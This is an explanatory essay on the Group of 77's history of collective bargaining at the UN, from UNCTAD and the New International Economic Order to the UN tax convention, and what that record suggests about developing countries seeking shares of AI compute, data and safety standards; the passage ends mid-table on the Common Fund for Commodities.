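# The Group of 77 as a precedent for developing-country bargaining over AI compute, data and safety standards

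## What is the Group of 77, and what might it bargain for in AI?

The Group of 77 (G77) is a coalition of 134 developing countries that negotiate as one bloc at the United Nations, mostly about trade, finance, development and technology. Seventy-seven states founded it in 1964, and it kept the name as its membership grew. *Southern Solidarity* (Draguljic and Anspach, 2025) estimates that G77 countries have 80 percent of the world's population. These countries also hold more than two-thirds of the votes in the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote.

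Apart from China, these countries own very little of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) asked for technology transfer, fair access to data and digital infrastructure, and voluntary funding to build AI capacity. It made the request at the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and others. The request raises the question of whether countries that hold most UN votes but almost no frontier AI can obtain a share of it by acting together. The Group has been trying something similar with other technologies for six decades, and its record offers some evidence.

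### From Geneva to Algiers, 1963–1967

The Group grew out of preparations for a world conference on trade. In December 1961 the General Assembly declared the 1960s the UN Development Decade and asked the Secretary-General to consult governments about holding such a conference. Karl Sauvant, who edited the Group's collected documents, recounts in the UN Chronicle (2014) that 19 of the 32 states on the preparatory committee were developing countries, and that 17 of them backed a Joint Statement of what they wanted from the conference in June 1963. The other two, El Salvador and Uruguay, which now chairs the Group, joined later that year, when the statement went to the General Assembly as a Joint Declaration on behalf of 75 states.

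The first UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) met in Geneva from 23 March to 16 June 1964. Delegations formed blocs during the bargaining, and on 15 June the developing countries issued the Joint Declaration of the Seventy-Seven, the Group's founding act. Its text still refers to "the seventy-five". According to the UN Chronicle essay, 77 developing countries belonged to the UN by then, but the Ivory Coast stayed out and the Latin American states refused to accept Cuba, which left 75. South Korea and South Vietnam, neither a UN member, brought the total to 77 after the Asian states accepted them. Regional groups thus decided who got in, and Cuba did not join until 1971.

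The signatories described their unity as an "indispensable instrument" for changing the policies of richer countries. The economist Raúl Prebisch, who ran the conference, encouraged them. He then led UNCTAD until 1969, after the General Assembly had made it a permanent body. Sauvant thinks the Group exists because each of these countries knew it was weak alone. He quotes Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, who in 1979 called the Group "a kind of trade union of the poor". The comparison is apt, but a trade union can strike, and it is much less obvious what the poorer countries could have withheld in 1964, or what they could withhold from AI companies now.

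Three years after Geneva, the Group's ministers met in Algiers and agreed their first full programme, the *Charter of Algiers* (1967). Much of it lists disappointments. Richer countries had accepted a unanimously agreed target of sending 1 percent of their national income to developing countries as finance, but the ministers noted that the actual flow had fallen from 0.87 percent of those countries' gross national product in 1961 to 0.62 percent in 1966.

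The Charter gives technology far less attention than commodity prices, tariffs, loans and shipping. The ministers observed that their countries were largely missing the benefits of modern technology because it required capital and skills they lacked, and that it was drawing away the few skilled people they had. Their remedy was technology transfer, which means passing on equipment, designs, know-how or legal rights so that the recipient can use a technology and build on it. Selling someone a finished machine, or a subscription to a chatbot, counts as transfer only if the buyer also gains the means to adapt it or make the next one.

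Under this heading, the Charter calls on developed countries to let manufacturers in developing countries use industrial patents on the best possible terms, to work to remove the restrictions on prices and markets that their own companies wrote into licences, and to tell their investors about opportunities in developing countries' export industries. All three requests are to governments, although the second concerns contracts between private companies. Governments can change patent law or forbid certain licence terms, but companies hold the know-how, and neither the Charter nor the Group's demands on AI include a way to make them share it.

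To promote the programme, the ministers sent six "goodwill missions" to the capitals of developed and socialist countries. Sauvant considers the effort a failure. Governments on both sides still left development to their technical ministries, and heads of state took it up only in the 1970s, when the Group got the General Assembly to adopt its programme for a New International Economic Order.

### How the Group works today

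The Charter of Algiers also sets out a loose organisation for the Group. Members undertook to consult continuously and to meet at ministerial level before each UNCTAD session to "harmonize" their positions. The Charter does not oblige members to vote together or penalise those that depart from a common position, so a common position lasts as long as the members want it to.

Draguljic and Anspach found that the Group of 77's solidarity in the UN General Assembly has held even as its members' incomes have diverged. Writing in the UN Chronicle, Sauvant attributes this solidarity partly to members trading favours among themselves, and partly to their having learned that a separate deal brings only a marginal concession, which may not last. He also acknowledges that richer countries courted individual members, that some members kept close ties to France or the United States, and that the oil price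 rises of the 1970s badly hurt the Group's oil importers. He argues that the importers stayed because turning on the oil exporters would not have made oil any cheaper.

A chair speaks for the Group and coordinates its work. The office rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. On 25 September 2026 members chose Rwanda by acclamation to succeed Uruguay in January 2027. Laura Noella Rwiliriza, a communications specialist, argues in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) that a year is too short to reshape the UN system but long enough to decide where to apply pressure. She wants Rwanda to focus on peacekeeping budgets, climate finance and the priorities of the next Secretary-General, and does not list AI. This is one commentator's view, but it shows that a chair has to divide its attention between AI and debt, trade and the climate.

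Besides operating in New York, the Group of 77 says it has chapters in Geneva, Nairobi, Paris, Rome and Vienna, each following the UN bodies in that city, while a Group of 24 in Washington deals with the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Chapters can have different chairs. Kenya took over in Geneva for 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Attends the Chairmanship handover ceremony of G77 and China* (2026). This division matters for AI because the two agencies that lead the secretariat of the Global Dialogue are based in different cities, the International Telecommunication Union in Geneva and UNESCO in Paris, so a position that diplomats agree on in New York still needs support in both.

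The foreign ministers meet every September. The South Summit of heads of state and government ranks above them and has met three times, in Havana in 2000, Doha in 2005 and Kampala in 2024. For its first decades the Group had no headquarters, secretariat or regular staff. It now has a secretariat at UN headquarters, which members fund through annual contributions, according to the Group of 77.

The Group of 77 lacks a middle layer of smaller working bodies. In 1974 it set up an expert working party, the Group of 27, with nine countries from each region and attendance open to any other member. The Group of 77 once credited that openness with making the working party "very effective and useful" for studying issues in depth. Novoselova and Baumann (2026) report that the Group of 27 no longer exists and that no regional subgroups or thematic working groups have taken over its role of representing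 members. *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (The Global Observatory, 2024), which draws on interviews with UN delegates, voting patterns and meeting records, reaches the related conclusion that the Group struggles to make inclusive decisions by consensus. An expert working party would probably be worth having again for a subject as technical as AI.

The UN climate convention secretariat's *List of Negotiating Groups* has 135 names under the Group of 77 and China. The usual count is 134 because it excludes the Cook Islands, which only has permission to attend the Group's climate meetings. The 134 include the State of Palestine, a UN observer without a vote in the General Assembly, so the bloc can cast at most 133 of the Assembly's 193 votes. Its members include rich countries such as Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and poor ones such as Burundi and Malawi.

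China is also on the membership list, though Beijing describes the relationship differently. In 2024 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the country "the closest cooperation partner of the G77" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 21, 2024*, 2024), and the bloc issues its statements as "the Group of 77 and China". Without China the bloc would lose only one vote, but China's place in it matters a good deal in the politics of AI. The bloc wants AI's owners to share, and it speaks jointly with one of the two largest. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes computing power, data and expertise as concentrated in a few Western countries, with China the notable exception, and places the dominant technology companies mainly in the United States and China.

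### Compute, models, data and standards

The Group might bargain for AI compute, data and safety standards, each of which is controlled by different parties. How much a UN vote in New York can achieve depends on who controls each one, because delegates there address governments and have no authority over companies.

Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models. Companies own most of it, and the United States hosts almost half of the world's data centres, as Okolo and Raji note. A company can sell chips, rent out time on them or give some away. The government of the country where it operates can restrict or permit exports, subsidise a data centre abroad, or open a public supercomputer to foreign researchers. A UN majority can do little more than urge governments to do these things.

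Models belong in the same category, because mostly the same kind of company controls them. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, so a model loses the label as newer ones overtake it. Training one costs too much for nearly every institution in the developing world. Okolo and Raji cite a 2024 projection that the cost would reach a billion dollars by 2027. Developers can keep such a model on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Customers then depend on the company continuing to sell access and on its government continuing to allow it.

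An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with enough compute can then run it on their own machines and adapt it to a local language or task. This leaves hardly anything to negotiate, since publishing the model once makes it available to every country.

How much the Group needs frontier models is disputed. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in August 2025, addressed the question in a November 2026 brief. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel told governments that they could use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build narrower ones, and that rented compute and carefully chosen local data were enough to adapt a language model at modest cost. If the panel is right,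 the coalition has less to gain from the leading companies than its speeches imply, and a better alternative if talks fail. But nobody has promised to publish the next set of weights, although developers cannot recall those already downloaded, and the panel itself said that success depends on compute, skills and institutions, which many members lack.

Data are different because no small group owns them all. Ministries hold health records and crop surveys, phone companies and online platforms hold records of their users' activity, and much text is on the open web. Every government can make laws for data held on its territory, so it can grant or refuse access without waiting for a resolution. Developing countries want data that others have, and they have data that others may want, though less of it is digital, since only 27 percent of people in low-income countries are online. Okolo and Raji,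 who give this figure, add that systems built on other people's data represent these countries' languages and cultures poorly. The UN panel considered data the layer with the highest value for reuse and the scarcest investment.

A safety standard is an agreed technical or procedural requirement for testing, documenting or limiting AI systems. Standards may be voluntary or legally binding. Parliaments, technical standards organisations, clubs of governments and AI companies all write them, so no single body can give developing countries a say in them all. Okolo and Raji point out that the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, are gaining influence although most developing countries had no part in them. They also say that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards through what they build. The Group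 of 77 maintains that the UN is the most legitimate forum for cooperation on AI. A majority of UN members could adopt their own principles, but they could not amend a European law or a company's testing procedure.

Each country can still legislate for its own market without anyone else's consent. Nigeria's House of Representatives gave four consolidated AI bills a second reading in December 2024, and the African Union has had a non-binding continental AI strategy since July 2024. Getting a company in California or Beijing to change its product to comply with a national law is harder, and depends largely on how much the company would lose by staying out of that market.

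## What can a majority at the UN do, and what can it not do?

The Group of 77's most obvious asset is its votes. Malawi's vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as that of the United States. *Chapter IV* of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the Assembly for "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, elections to the Security Council, the admission or expulsion of members, and the budget. Everything else needs a simple majority. Members can add a category to the two-thirds list by simple majority, so a minority cannot raise the threshold on its own.

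Both thresholds apply only to votes cast for or against, because the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* treat members that abstain as not voting. At least 97 of the 193 members must be present for any decision, but they can abstain.

The Group has 133 votes and all other states have 60. If every state votes and both sides hold together, the Group wins with 69 percent, enough for either a simple or a two-thirds majority. On an ordinary question, which needs a simple majority, 36 of its members could vote against the text and it would still pass by 97 to 96. If members abstain instead, the Group can lose 72 of them and still win by 61 to 60. When two-thirds is required, it can lose only four members if they vote against, or 13 if they abstain. In practice it can lose more than this, because many richer states abstain when they dislike a text.

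Actual totals are lower because some delegations miss votes and a member that owes two full years' contributions can lose its vote. Members must also agree to form a majority. In late 2025 the Assembly split 74 to 74, with 18 abstentions, over an amendment to a resolution on the rights of persons with disabilities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. After a long procedural argument, it voted 76 to 75 to postpone the matter.

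### What an Assembly vote binds

On most subjects, the Charter allows the Assembly only to discuss and recommend. A resolution urging governments to transfer AI technology is a recommendation however large its majority, and a state that ignores it breaks no law. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists the exceptions, which concern the running of the UN itself and include approving the regular budget, electing members of the UN's councils and admitting new states.

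The Assembly's power over the budget is the exception with the most obvious use for AI. The Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, who must pay their shares. In principle, two-thirds of the voting members could put an AI training programme into the regular budget and oblige the United States to pay part of the bill. But the money could be hard to collect. Under the Charter, a member that does not pay loses its vote only when its debt reaches two years' contributions. One committee's rapporteur told the Assembly in late 2025 that a "liquidity crisis" had marked the session, the United Nations reported. In July 2026 the Group requested voluntary funding, which does not use the Assembly's budget power.

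A majority can also create new bodies, as the Assembly did with its AI panel and the Global Dialogue. It can open treaty negotiations and set their scope and deadline. This is probably its most useful power, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. The countries that own a technology can therefore stay out of a treaty that regulates it, as several did over the seabed-mining rules in the 1982 law of the sea treaty.

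### How the Group makes a position

*The Group of 77 in UNCTAD*, Williams's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, gives the fullest account of how the Group arrives at its demands, though it is old and draws on interviews he conducted in Geneva between 1976 and 1979. A country interested in a subject first sounded out a few members of its regional group, then brought a draft resolution to the group's meeting. If the draft failed to win consensus there, it usually went no further, though its sponsor could try again before the whole Group if other regions liked it. A draft that won consensus became the region's official position, and the regions then tried to combine their positions into one. The regions often postponed meetings because one of them had not finished.

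The Group decided by consensus at every stage, so in theory each member had a veto. Members kept this from paralysing the Group by entering reservations on texts they fundamentally disliked. Otherwise they relied on persuasion, appealing to shared values or arguing that a proposal would benefit the doubters in the long run. Williams found very little deliberate trading of one proposal for another, and even an "inbuilt hostility" to it. The regions tended to settle on what he calls "portmanteau resolutions", which included everybody's demands. Once a region had reached its own compromise, it was reluctant to reopen it to accommodate the others.

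Between 1964 and 1980, only Brazil, India and Yugoslavia of the Group's members, and to a lesser extent Argentina, Nigeria and Pakistan, had enough staff in Geneva to deal competently with every subject. Missions with one or two professionals specialised in a few areas. Most members took their economic arguments from the UNCTAD secretariat, whose officials sometimes drafted resolutions and found delegates to sponsor them. Members' capacities have changed since then, but a common position on AI probably also depends on a few capitals and on whichever UN agency supplies the analysis.

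The Group then negotiates with the richer states. In New York, much of this happens in the Second Committee, the Assembly's committee for economic and financial matters, which approves drafts before the full Assembly votes on them. The Group's chair submits the joint draft, and delegations go through it in informal meetings. If they agree, the committee can adopt the text by consensus, without a vote. If they do not, the Group can put its own version to a vote. Opponents may propose amendments, which the committee votes on first, and any delegation can ask for a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes how each state voted.

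### Whether members vote together

Draguljic and Anspach find that the Group's solidarity has lasted, and recent votes in the UN's Second Committee fit that finding. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) records how every state voted on four texts that Iraq, then the Group's chair, submitted on its behalf in November 2025.

| Subject of the Group's text | For-against-abstaining | Dissenting members include |
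|---|---|---|
| Unilateral economic measures | 123-15-39 | Argentina and Paraguay against, Bolivia abstaining |
| Trade | 124-2-47 | Argentina against |
| International financial system | 167-3-8 | Argentina against, El Salvador and Paraguay abstaining |
| External debt | 126-3-49 | Argentina and Grenada against, Paraguay abstaining |

Grenada later explained that it had meant to vote for the debt text. Argentina, one of the Group's founders, voted with the United States all four times. Members were slightly less united over wording. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Rwanda, Tanzania and Timor-Leste voted for a European Union amendment to the trade text, which failed by 54 votes to 103. Rwanda, the Group's next chair, said afterwards that it had not intended to take part in that vote. All five then voted for the Group's text as a whole.

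These figures probably overstate the Group's unity. Its members vote on positions they have already agreed among themselves, so the subjects that divide them most may never reach a vote. Supporting a text on debt or trade also requires little sacrifice from a developing country. None of the four votes required any members to give up aid, investment or access to a technology for the benefit of the others, which would have been a harder test.

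The committee has moved away from consensus. In 2023 it approved a resolution on external debt without a vote, and the United States joined the consensus, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation*. Two years later the same subject led to the divided vote shown in the table, and all 41 of the committee's resolutions went to recorded votes in the full Assembly. The American delegate, speaking about another committee's texts, told the Assembly that his country had negotiated "only where we saw opportunities to advance US priorities", the United Nations reported. The Group now has less reason to weaken its drafts to win American support, but the drafts are also less likely to influence the country where much of the world's AI industry is based.

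### Why unity does not buy concessions

Combining members' demands keeps the Group together because members don't have to choose among them. Suppose one region wants cheap computing time, another wants payment for its data and a third wants seats on a standards body. No member loses anything by supporting a draft that asks for all three. But if the other side offers computing time on condition that the Group drops its claim to payment, the first region gains and the second loses, and the Group has to reopen a bargain that may have taken months to reach.

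The political scientist Robert Rothstein made the classic case against this way of negotiating in *Global Bargaining* (1979), after observing UNCTAD's 1976 conference in Nairobi. *A Moment of Possibility* (Nicholls 2019) recounts that Rothstein saw the two sides discuss broad principles without ever moving on to practical details. He thought the Group's insistence on massive and immediate change "only guaranteed immobility", and that the Group would have done better to accept steady, smaller gains.

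Rothstein blamed the deadlock only partly on the Group's procedures. Rouzier and Dougna's review, *Rothstein, Robert L. Global Bargaining* (1980), lists the other causes he gave. The two sides disagreed about whether free markets were fair to poor countries, and the richer states would accept a new order only if they kept their advantages. Some of the better-off developing countries were unwilling to bear their share of the burden of change, and richer governments did not trust UNCTAD to be neutral. The reviewers thought several of his proposed reforms were too risky or too limited and would leave UNCTAD of little use to the countries it was meant to help.

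Thomas Weiss and Amrita Narlikar later concluded that the Group's tactics had doomed the talks from the start. Narlikar argued that a bloc of this kind is good at making proposals and blocking other people's, but too inflexible to negotiate. Nicholls disputes this, and his best evidence is about debt. Weiss had written that the Group demanded relief on the debts of all developing countries, which alarmed members worried about their credit ratings. In fact, its 1976 programme sought relief only for countries that wanted it, and asked for the official debts of the least developed, landlocked and island states to be cancelled.

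Nicholls is right that the Group could tailor a demand to its members' different needs. But the debt text does not show that it could give up one demand in return for another, which is harder. Nicholls himself attributes the stalemate to the oil exporters withdrawing the support they had promised. If so, how the Group drafted its demands mattered less than the fact that the richer states had little to fear from refusing them.

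### A simple model of bargaining

The simplest model of bargaining makes this last point more exact. Each side gets its outside option, which is what it would have without an agreement, plus half of the surplus, which is the deal's value minus both outside options. The model is a special case of the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950.

Suppose a deal over some technology is worth 100 in total. Without it, the companies and governments that hold the technology would still have 80, because they can sell elsewhere, and the coalition of countries that want it would have 5. These are the two sides' outside options, and the deal adds a surplus of 15. If they split the surplus equally, the coalition gets 12.5 and the holders get 87.5. If the coalition can lower the holders' outside option to 50 by withholding something they need, such as minerals or access to a market, the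 surplus grows to 45 and the coalition gets 27.5. These numbers are invented, but under an equal split the coalition's share is always the value of the deal, plus its own outside option, minus the holders' outside option, all divided by two.

| Situation | Holders' outside option | Coalition's outside option | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 5 | 12.5 |
| A vote that changes neither option | 80 | 5 | 12.5 |
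| The coalition withholds something | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Withholding also costs the coalition its 5 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| The coalition finds a better alternative | 80 | 15 | 17.5 |

A boycott that hurts both sides equally gains the coalition nothing, because only the difference between the two sides' outside options matters. A better alternative, such as a good open-weight model, helps the coalition without a threat. If that alternative were worth more than 20, the two sides' combined payoff would be higher without a deal, so no deal could benefit both.

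The model splits the surplus equally, but a government that urgently needs a technology may settle for less than half. It also assumes that both sides know each other's options and believe each other's threats. Finally, it treats each side as a single party, although AI companies compete with each other and the coalition's members can make separate deals. In the 1970s, some of the diplomats Williams studied worried that richer states could satisfy some of the Group's members by offering less than the Group had asked for.

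Votes can also matter in two ways that the table misses. First, they can give a demand legitimacy. A government that wants developing countries' support on other matters may find it awkward to keep refusing a demand that 130 states have endorsed. If this lowers the holders' outside option from 80 to 76, the coalition's share rises to 14.5, a small gain. Second, votes can help set the agenda. The model assumes that the two sides are already bargaining. If the holders refuse to meet at all, the coalition has only its outside option of 5, so a vote that opens serious talks could add another 7.5, provided the holders attend and have some reason to reach a deal.

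### The UN tax convention

Tax is the best recent test of this agenda-setting power. International tax rules go back to the League of Nations, which produced the first model treaties in 1928 (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). More recently, the OECD has been the main forum. Many developing countries complain that it makes the rules without them and that multinational companies pay them too little tax as a result.

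In November 2023 Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, asked the Second Committee to support a UN framework convention on tax, a binding treaty to which states could later add more detailed agreements. The United Kingdom proposed deleting the word "convention", leaving only a "framework". The committee rejected that amendment by 107 votes to 55, with 16 abstentions, and approved the African text by 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions, the United Nations reported. Those abstaining on the African text included Costa Rica, El Salvador, Peru and the United Arab Emirates, all members of the Group of 77. Switzerland's delegate warned that a process based on a simple majority could produce rules that few countries would implement.

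A year later the committee approved the mandate for the negotiations by 125 votes to 9, with 46 abstentions, according to the tax news service RegFollower. The nine opponents were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union had asked for separate votes that day on two paragraphs, one of which it criticised for omitting any commitment to decide by broad consensus. One paragraph drew 48 votes against and the other 47. These votes suggest that most of the 48 states that had voted no the year before still disliked the terms but chose not to vote against the whole text.

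They also chose to take part. If a European government had stayed away, other countries would have written rules that might later apply to its companies' foreign earnings. The United States walked out in February 2025, as the negotiating committee was organising its work. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) confirmed after the November 2025 session that the country was not participating. The majority could start the talks without the United States, home to many of the largest digital companies, but could not make it attend.

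The talks have nevertheless produced detailed legal texts. By September 2026 the officials leading them had published formal drafts of three binding agreements, according to *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) by Eurodad, a campaign network. These are the convention itself and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones, and one on handling tax disputes. Delegates went through the drafts in New York in August. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) describes broad support for the principle that two countries should not both claim the right to tax the same income as its source, but no agreement on which country's claim should come first. OECD members wanted the convention to recognise existing agreements on sharing tax information. African delegates refused, and Kenya pointed out that many UN members had been absent when others wrote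 those agreements.

At the same session, the official leading the talks on the services protocol said that negotiators would seek consensus but would decide by majority if they could not reach it. Some European delegates responded by asking to let each country choose which of the protocol's provisions would apply to its existing tax treaties. That choice would let a government decline the provisions it had opposed, so outvoting it on the text would achieve little.

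Developing countries have an advantage in tax negotiations that they mostly lack in AI. A government can tax foreign digital companies' sales in its own market without waiting for a treaty, though it may face trade retaliation. The companies' home governments therefore have something to gain from common rules. A country could not obtain advanced chips or the weights of a frontier model by passing a comparable law, so developing countries would have less leverage if they used a UN vote to open negotiations on sharing them.

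A revised draft of the convention appeared on 16 November 2026. Another campaign group, the Center for Economic and Social Rights, says in *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* that it left several of the most important questions open. Delegates began discussing the draft in Nairobi on 30 November, in a session due to run until 10 December. Bajpai reports that three more sessions are due in 2027, before the final texts go to the General Assembly that September.

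At the end of the first week of talks in Nairobi, Ireland set out the position of all 27 EU states. *UN tax convention* (2025), a running record of the talks by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, summarises that position. The EU states want a convention that complements the existing system, optional protocols, and broad consensus in the conference that will oversee the treaty. They also want any duty to change existing commitments to apply only to states that explicitly accept it. If the other delegations agree to all this, African countries will get the treaty they wanted, but European governments will be able to sign it without changing much.

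## What happened when the Group demanded technology and a new economic order?

In 1974 the Group of 77 had a source of leverage it had lacked at its founding, because some of its members sold oil. Arab producers cut output in October 1973, and by January the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had roughly quadrupled the price of crude. The American economist Fred Bergsten warned in *Foreign Policy* that exporters of other raw materials might follow, and many of their governments hoped to. Sauvant (2014) recalls in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations* that developing countries "saw themselves in the ascendancy".

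They also had a grievance against foreign companies. ITT, an American telephone company, had interfered in Chilean politics, and President Salvador Allende raised this at the General Assembly in December 1972. His speech prompted governments to consider common rules for transnational corporations, firms that control productive assets abroad.

But most of the Group's members imported oil, so the minority that exported it held the Group's leverage while the others paid more for fuel.

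### The votes of 1974

At Algeria's request, the General Assembly met in special session in April 1974 to discuss raw materials and development. On 1 May it adopted a Declaration and a Programme of Action on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order (NIEO), the Group's plan for changing the rules of trade, finance and technology in developing countries' favour. The Programme included two codes of conduct, one for technology transfer and one for transnational corporations. The Assembly adopted both texts without a vote, but several richer countries entered strong reservations, so the consensus committed them to very little.

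In December, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States*, which Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, had proposed two years earlier. Article 2 gives every state the right to regulate foreign investors and to nationalise their property for "appropriate compensation", with its own courts settling any dispute unless the states concerned agree otherwise. Article 5 protects producers' associations such as OPEC from retaliation. On technology, Article 13 gives every state the right to benefit from scientific advances, but other states need only "facilitate" access. The Charter was thus firmer about what developing countries could already do on their own territory than about what they needed from other states.

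The Assembly adopted the Charter on 12 December by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *2315th Plenary Meeting* (1974) lists Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany as voting against. Austria, Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain abstained. These 16 states were home to most of the companies that the Charter concerned. Australia, New Zealand and Sweden voted in favour, as did China and the Soviet bloc.

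One of the main objections concerned compensation. Canada's delegate said that Article 2 would let a state take foreign property without paying for it, and complained that it did not mention international law. Canada had wanted more time to negotiate. Six days earlier, in the Second Committee, the United States had supported a proposal to continue the talks for another year, which the committee rejected by 81 votes to 20, with 15 abstentions. The American delegate warned that a charter would mean nothing without the agreement of the few countries that mattered most in the world economy.

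In 1977 the arbitrator René-Jean Dupuy gave this warning some legal force. He had to decide which rules applied to Libya's nationalisation of property belonging to two American oil companies. After looking at who had voted for each UN resolution on the subject, he concluded that Article 2 of the Charter did not state existing law, because the main market economies had not accepted it, even though 120 states had voted for the Charter. He relied instead on a weaker 1962 resolution that both richer and poorer states had supported.

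Some of the 120 states that voted for the Charter did not intend to use the rights it set out. Thailand's delegate told the Assembly that his country had never nationalised foreign property, that it had promised approved investors by law that it never would, and that it had voted yes to avoid obstructing other developing countries. The Group's members divided more openly over Article 3, under which states should consult their neighbours before exploiting shared resources such as rivers. Brazil and seven other developing countries voted against the article, and Brazil's delegate accused Argentina of withholding information about its own dams. China's delegate supported the Charter but said that it would remain "only a text on paper" without further struggle.

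### The technology code

A UN conference began negotiating the technology code in 1978. UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985) gives the text as it stood after six sessions. The draft does not count the mere sale or lease of goods as technology transfer. Delegates had agreed on most of the chapters about how buyers and sellers should behave. Under the draft, suppliers should charge fair and reasonable prices, disclose safety risks they know of, and take account of requests to train local staff. Where practicable, they should also "unpackage" an offer by giving separate information about each part, so that the buyer can judge what it needs.

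Developed-country governments accepted weaker duties. They agreed that they should give developing countries the "freest and fullest possible access" to technologies "not subject to private decisions", and should facilitate access to technologies that companies controlled "to the extent practicable". Companies controlled most commercial technology, so the stronger promise covered the smaller part of what the Group wanted. Applied to AI today, the same wording would do more to open a public supercomputer than to release a company's frontier model.

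One of the three remaining disputes was over the code's legal force. The Group argued in its version of the preamble that only a legally binding instrument could regulate technology transfer effectively. The richer market economies, which negotiated at UNCTAD as Group B, wanted guidelines. The conference president suggested "universally acceptable recommendations", with another conference five years later to reconsider the code's legal status.

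The delegates also disagreed about restrictive practices, the licence terms that the Group had complained about in 1967. The draft lists 14 of them, including terms that forbid the buyer to export, do its own research or challenge a patent, and terms that require it to hand back any improvements it makes. Group B wanted to prohibit many of these terms only when they were "unreasonable" or "undue".

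This wording reflected two tests. Suppose a foreign company licenses a fertiliser process to a Kenyan firm and forbids it to export. Under the competition test, which Group B favoured, the ban is objectionable only if it harms competition in the relevant market. Under the development test, which the Group favoured, the ban may also be objectionable because it holds back Kenyan industry. The development test would have given the buyer's government much more room to intervene.

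The third dispute was about which country's law should govern a contract. Group B and the socialist states were willing to let the parties choose, subject to some mandatory rules. The Group wanted this choice to depend on the law of the buyer's country. Delegates agreed on so little that the chapter had no main text, and the secretariat put the rival proposals in an appendix.

The talks finally broke down over dealings between a parent company and its subsidiary. Raghavan's report from Geneva, *United Nations* (1985), describes two nights of negotiation in which delegates drafted a compromise that would accept restrictive terms between related companies if the terms complied with the buying country's laws and declared development policies. Group sources told Raghavan that the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States refused. Companies transferred much of their technology to their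 own subsidiaries, so exempting these dealings would have left a large part of the trade outside the chapter.

Years of consultations changed nothing, and in 1994 governments concluded the agreement on trade-related intellectual property known as TRIPS, which allows countries to act against licence terms that harm competition. UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995) treats this as the end of the argument over which of the two tests to use, and the head of UNCTAD recommended formally suspending the talks. TRIPS gives three examples of abusive terms, all of which resemble practices on the draft code's list. The Group therefore helped identify the problem, but the binding treaty used Group B's test and left each country to write its own prohibitions.

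### The code on transnational corporations

The corporations code came closer to success. A working group met twice a year from 1977 to 1982, and by the end it had agreed on two-thirds of the draft's 71 provisions. Its chair counted only "five or six hard core difficulties". The Group got much of what it wanted on company conduct, including rules on taxes, disclosure, consumer protection and respect for national development policies. Richer states accepted these readily because they had already written similar voluntary guidelines at the OECD in 1976.

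In return, developed countries wanted rules on how governments should treat companies, including compensation for nationalised property under international law and access to international arbitration. Developing countries objected that they had played no part in making that law, and Latin American governments insisted that foreign investors should have no more rights than local ones. Each side wanted binding rules for the other's conduct and looser ones for its own. Sauvant thinks they could have agreed, since most states could probably have accepted a duty to honour their "international obligations", a phrase vague enough for each side to interpret in its own way.

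Formal progress nevertheless stopped after 1983. In 1990 the Mexican diplomat chairing the talks, Miguel Marin-Bosch, asked the Western delegates for wording they could accept on the outstanding points and put it into his own draft. They still refused it. By his account, their reaction was that the code "did not smell right". In March 1991 the American government instructed its embassies to "quietly build a consensus against further negotiations", calling the code "a relic of another era". It told them to approach officials responsible for investment rather than those who dealt with the UN.

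Delegates met for the last time in July 1992. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Economic and Social Council* (1992) records their view that consensus was impossible and that changes in the world economy and the importance of attracting foreign investment required a fresh approach. Farooq Sobhan, the Bangladeshi ambassador who chaired the meeting, later told Sauvant that neither developed nor developing countries were interested in continuing. The UN formally ended the process in 1993.

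### The Common Fund for Commodities

The third demand was for money to stabilise the prices of exports such as cocoa, copper and rubber. The manager of a buffer stock supports a commodity's price by buying when it is low, and sells when it is high. Producers and consumers had set up a few separate schemes of this kind. Gamani Corea, the Sri Lankan economist who led UNCTAD from 1974 to 1984, wanted a common fund to finance them together. Pooling can save money because commodity prices don't necessarily all fall at once.

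The Common Fund for Commodities, the institution that eventually resulted, says $6 billion was first sought for this purpose. According to the London research institute ODI, UNCTAD also proposed a separate account, or "second window", for longer-term measures, with up to $500 million for the first three years. By the end of the decade Corea himself was defending a much smaller fund. In *The Common Fund in the Integrated Programme for Commodities* (1979), he described a single round of contributions worth $500 million and thought that no substantive barrier to agreement remained.

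| Purpose | First sought | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer stocks | $6 billion: $2 billion from governments, $4 billion in loans | $400 million |
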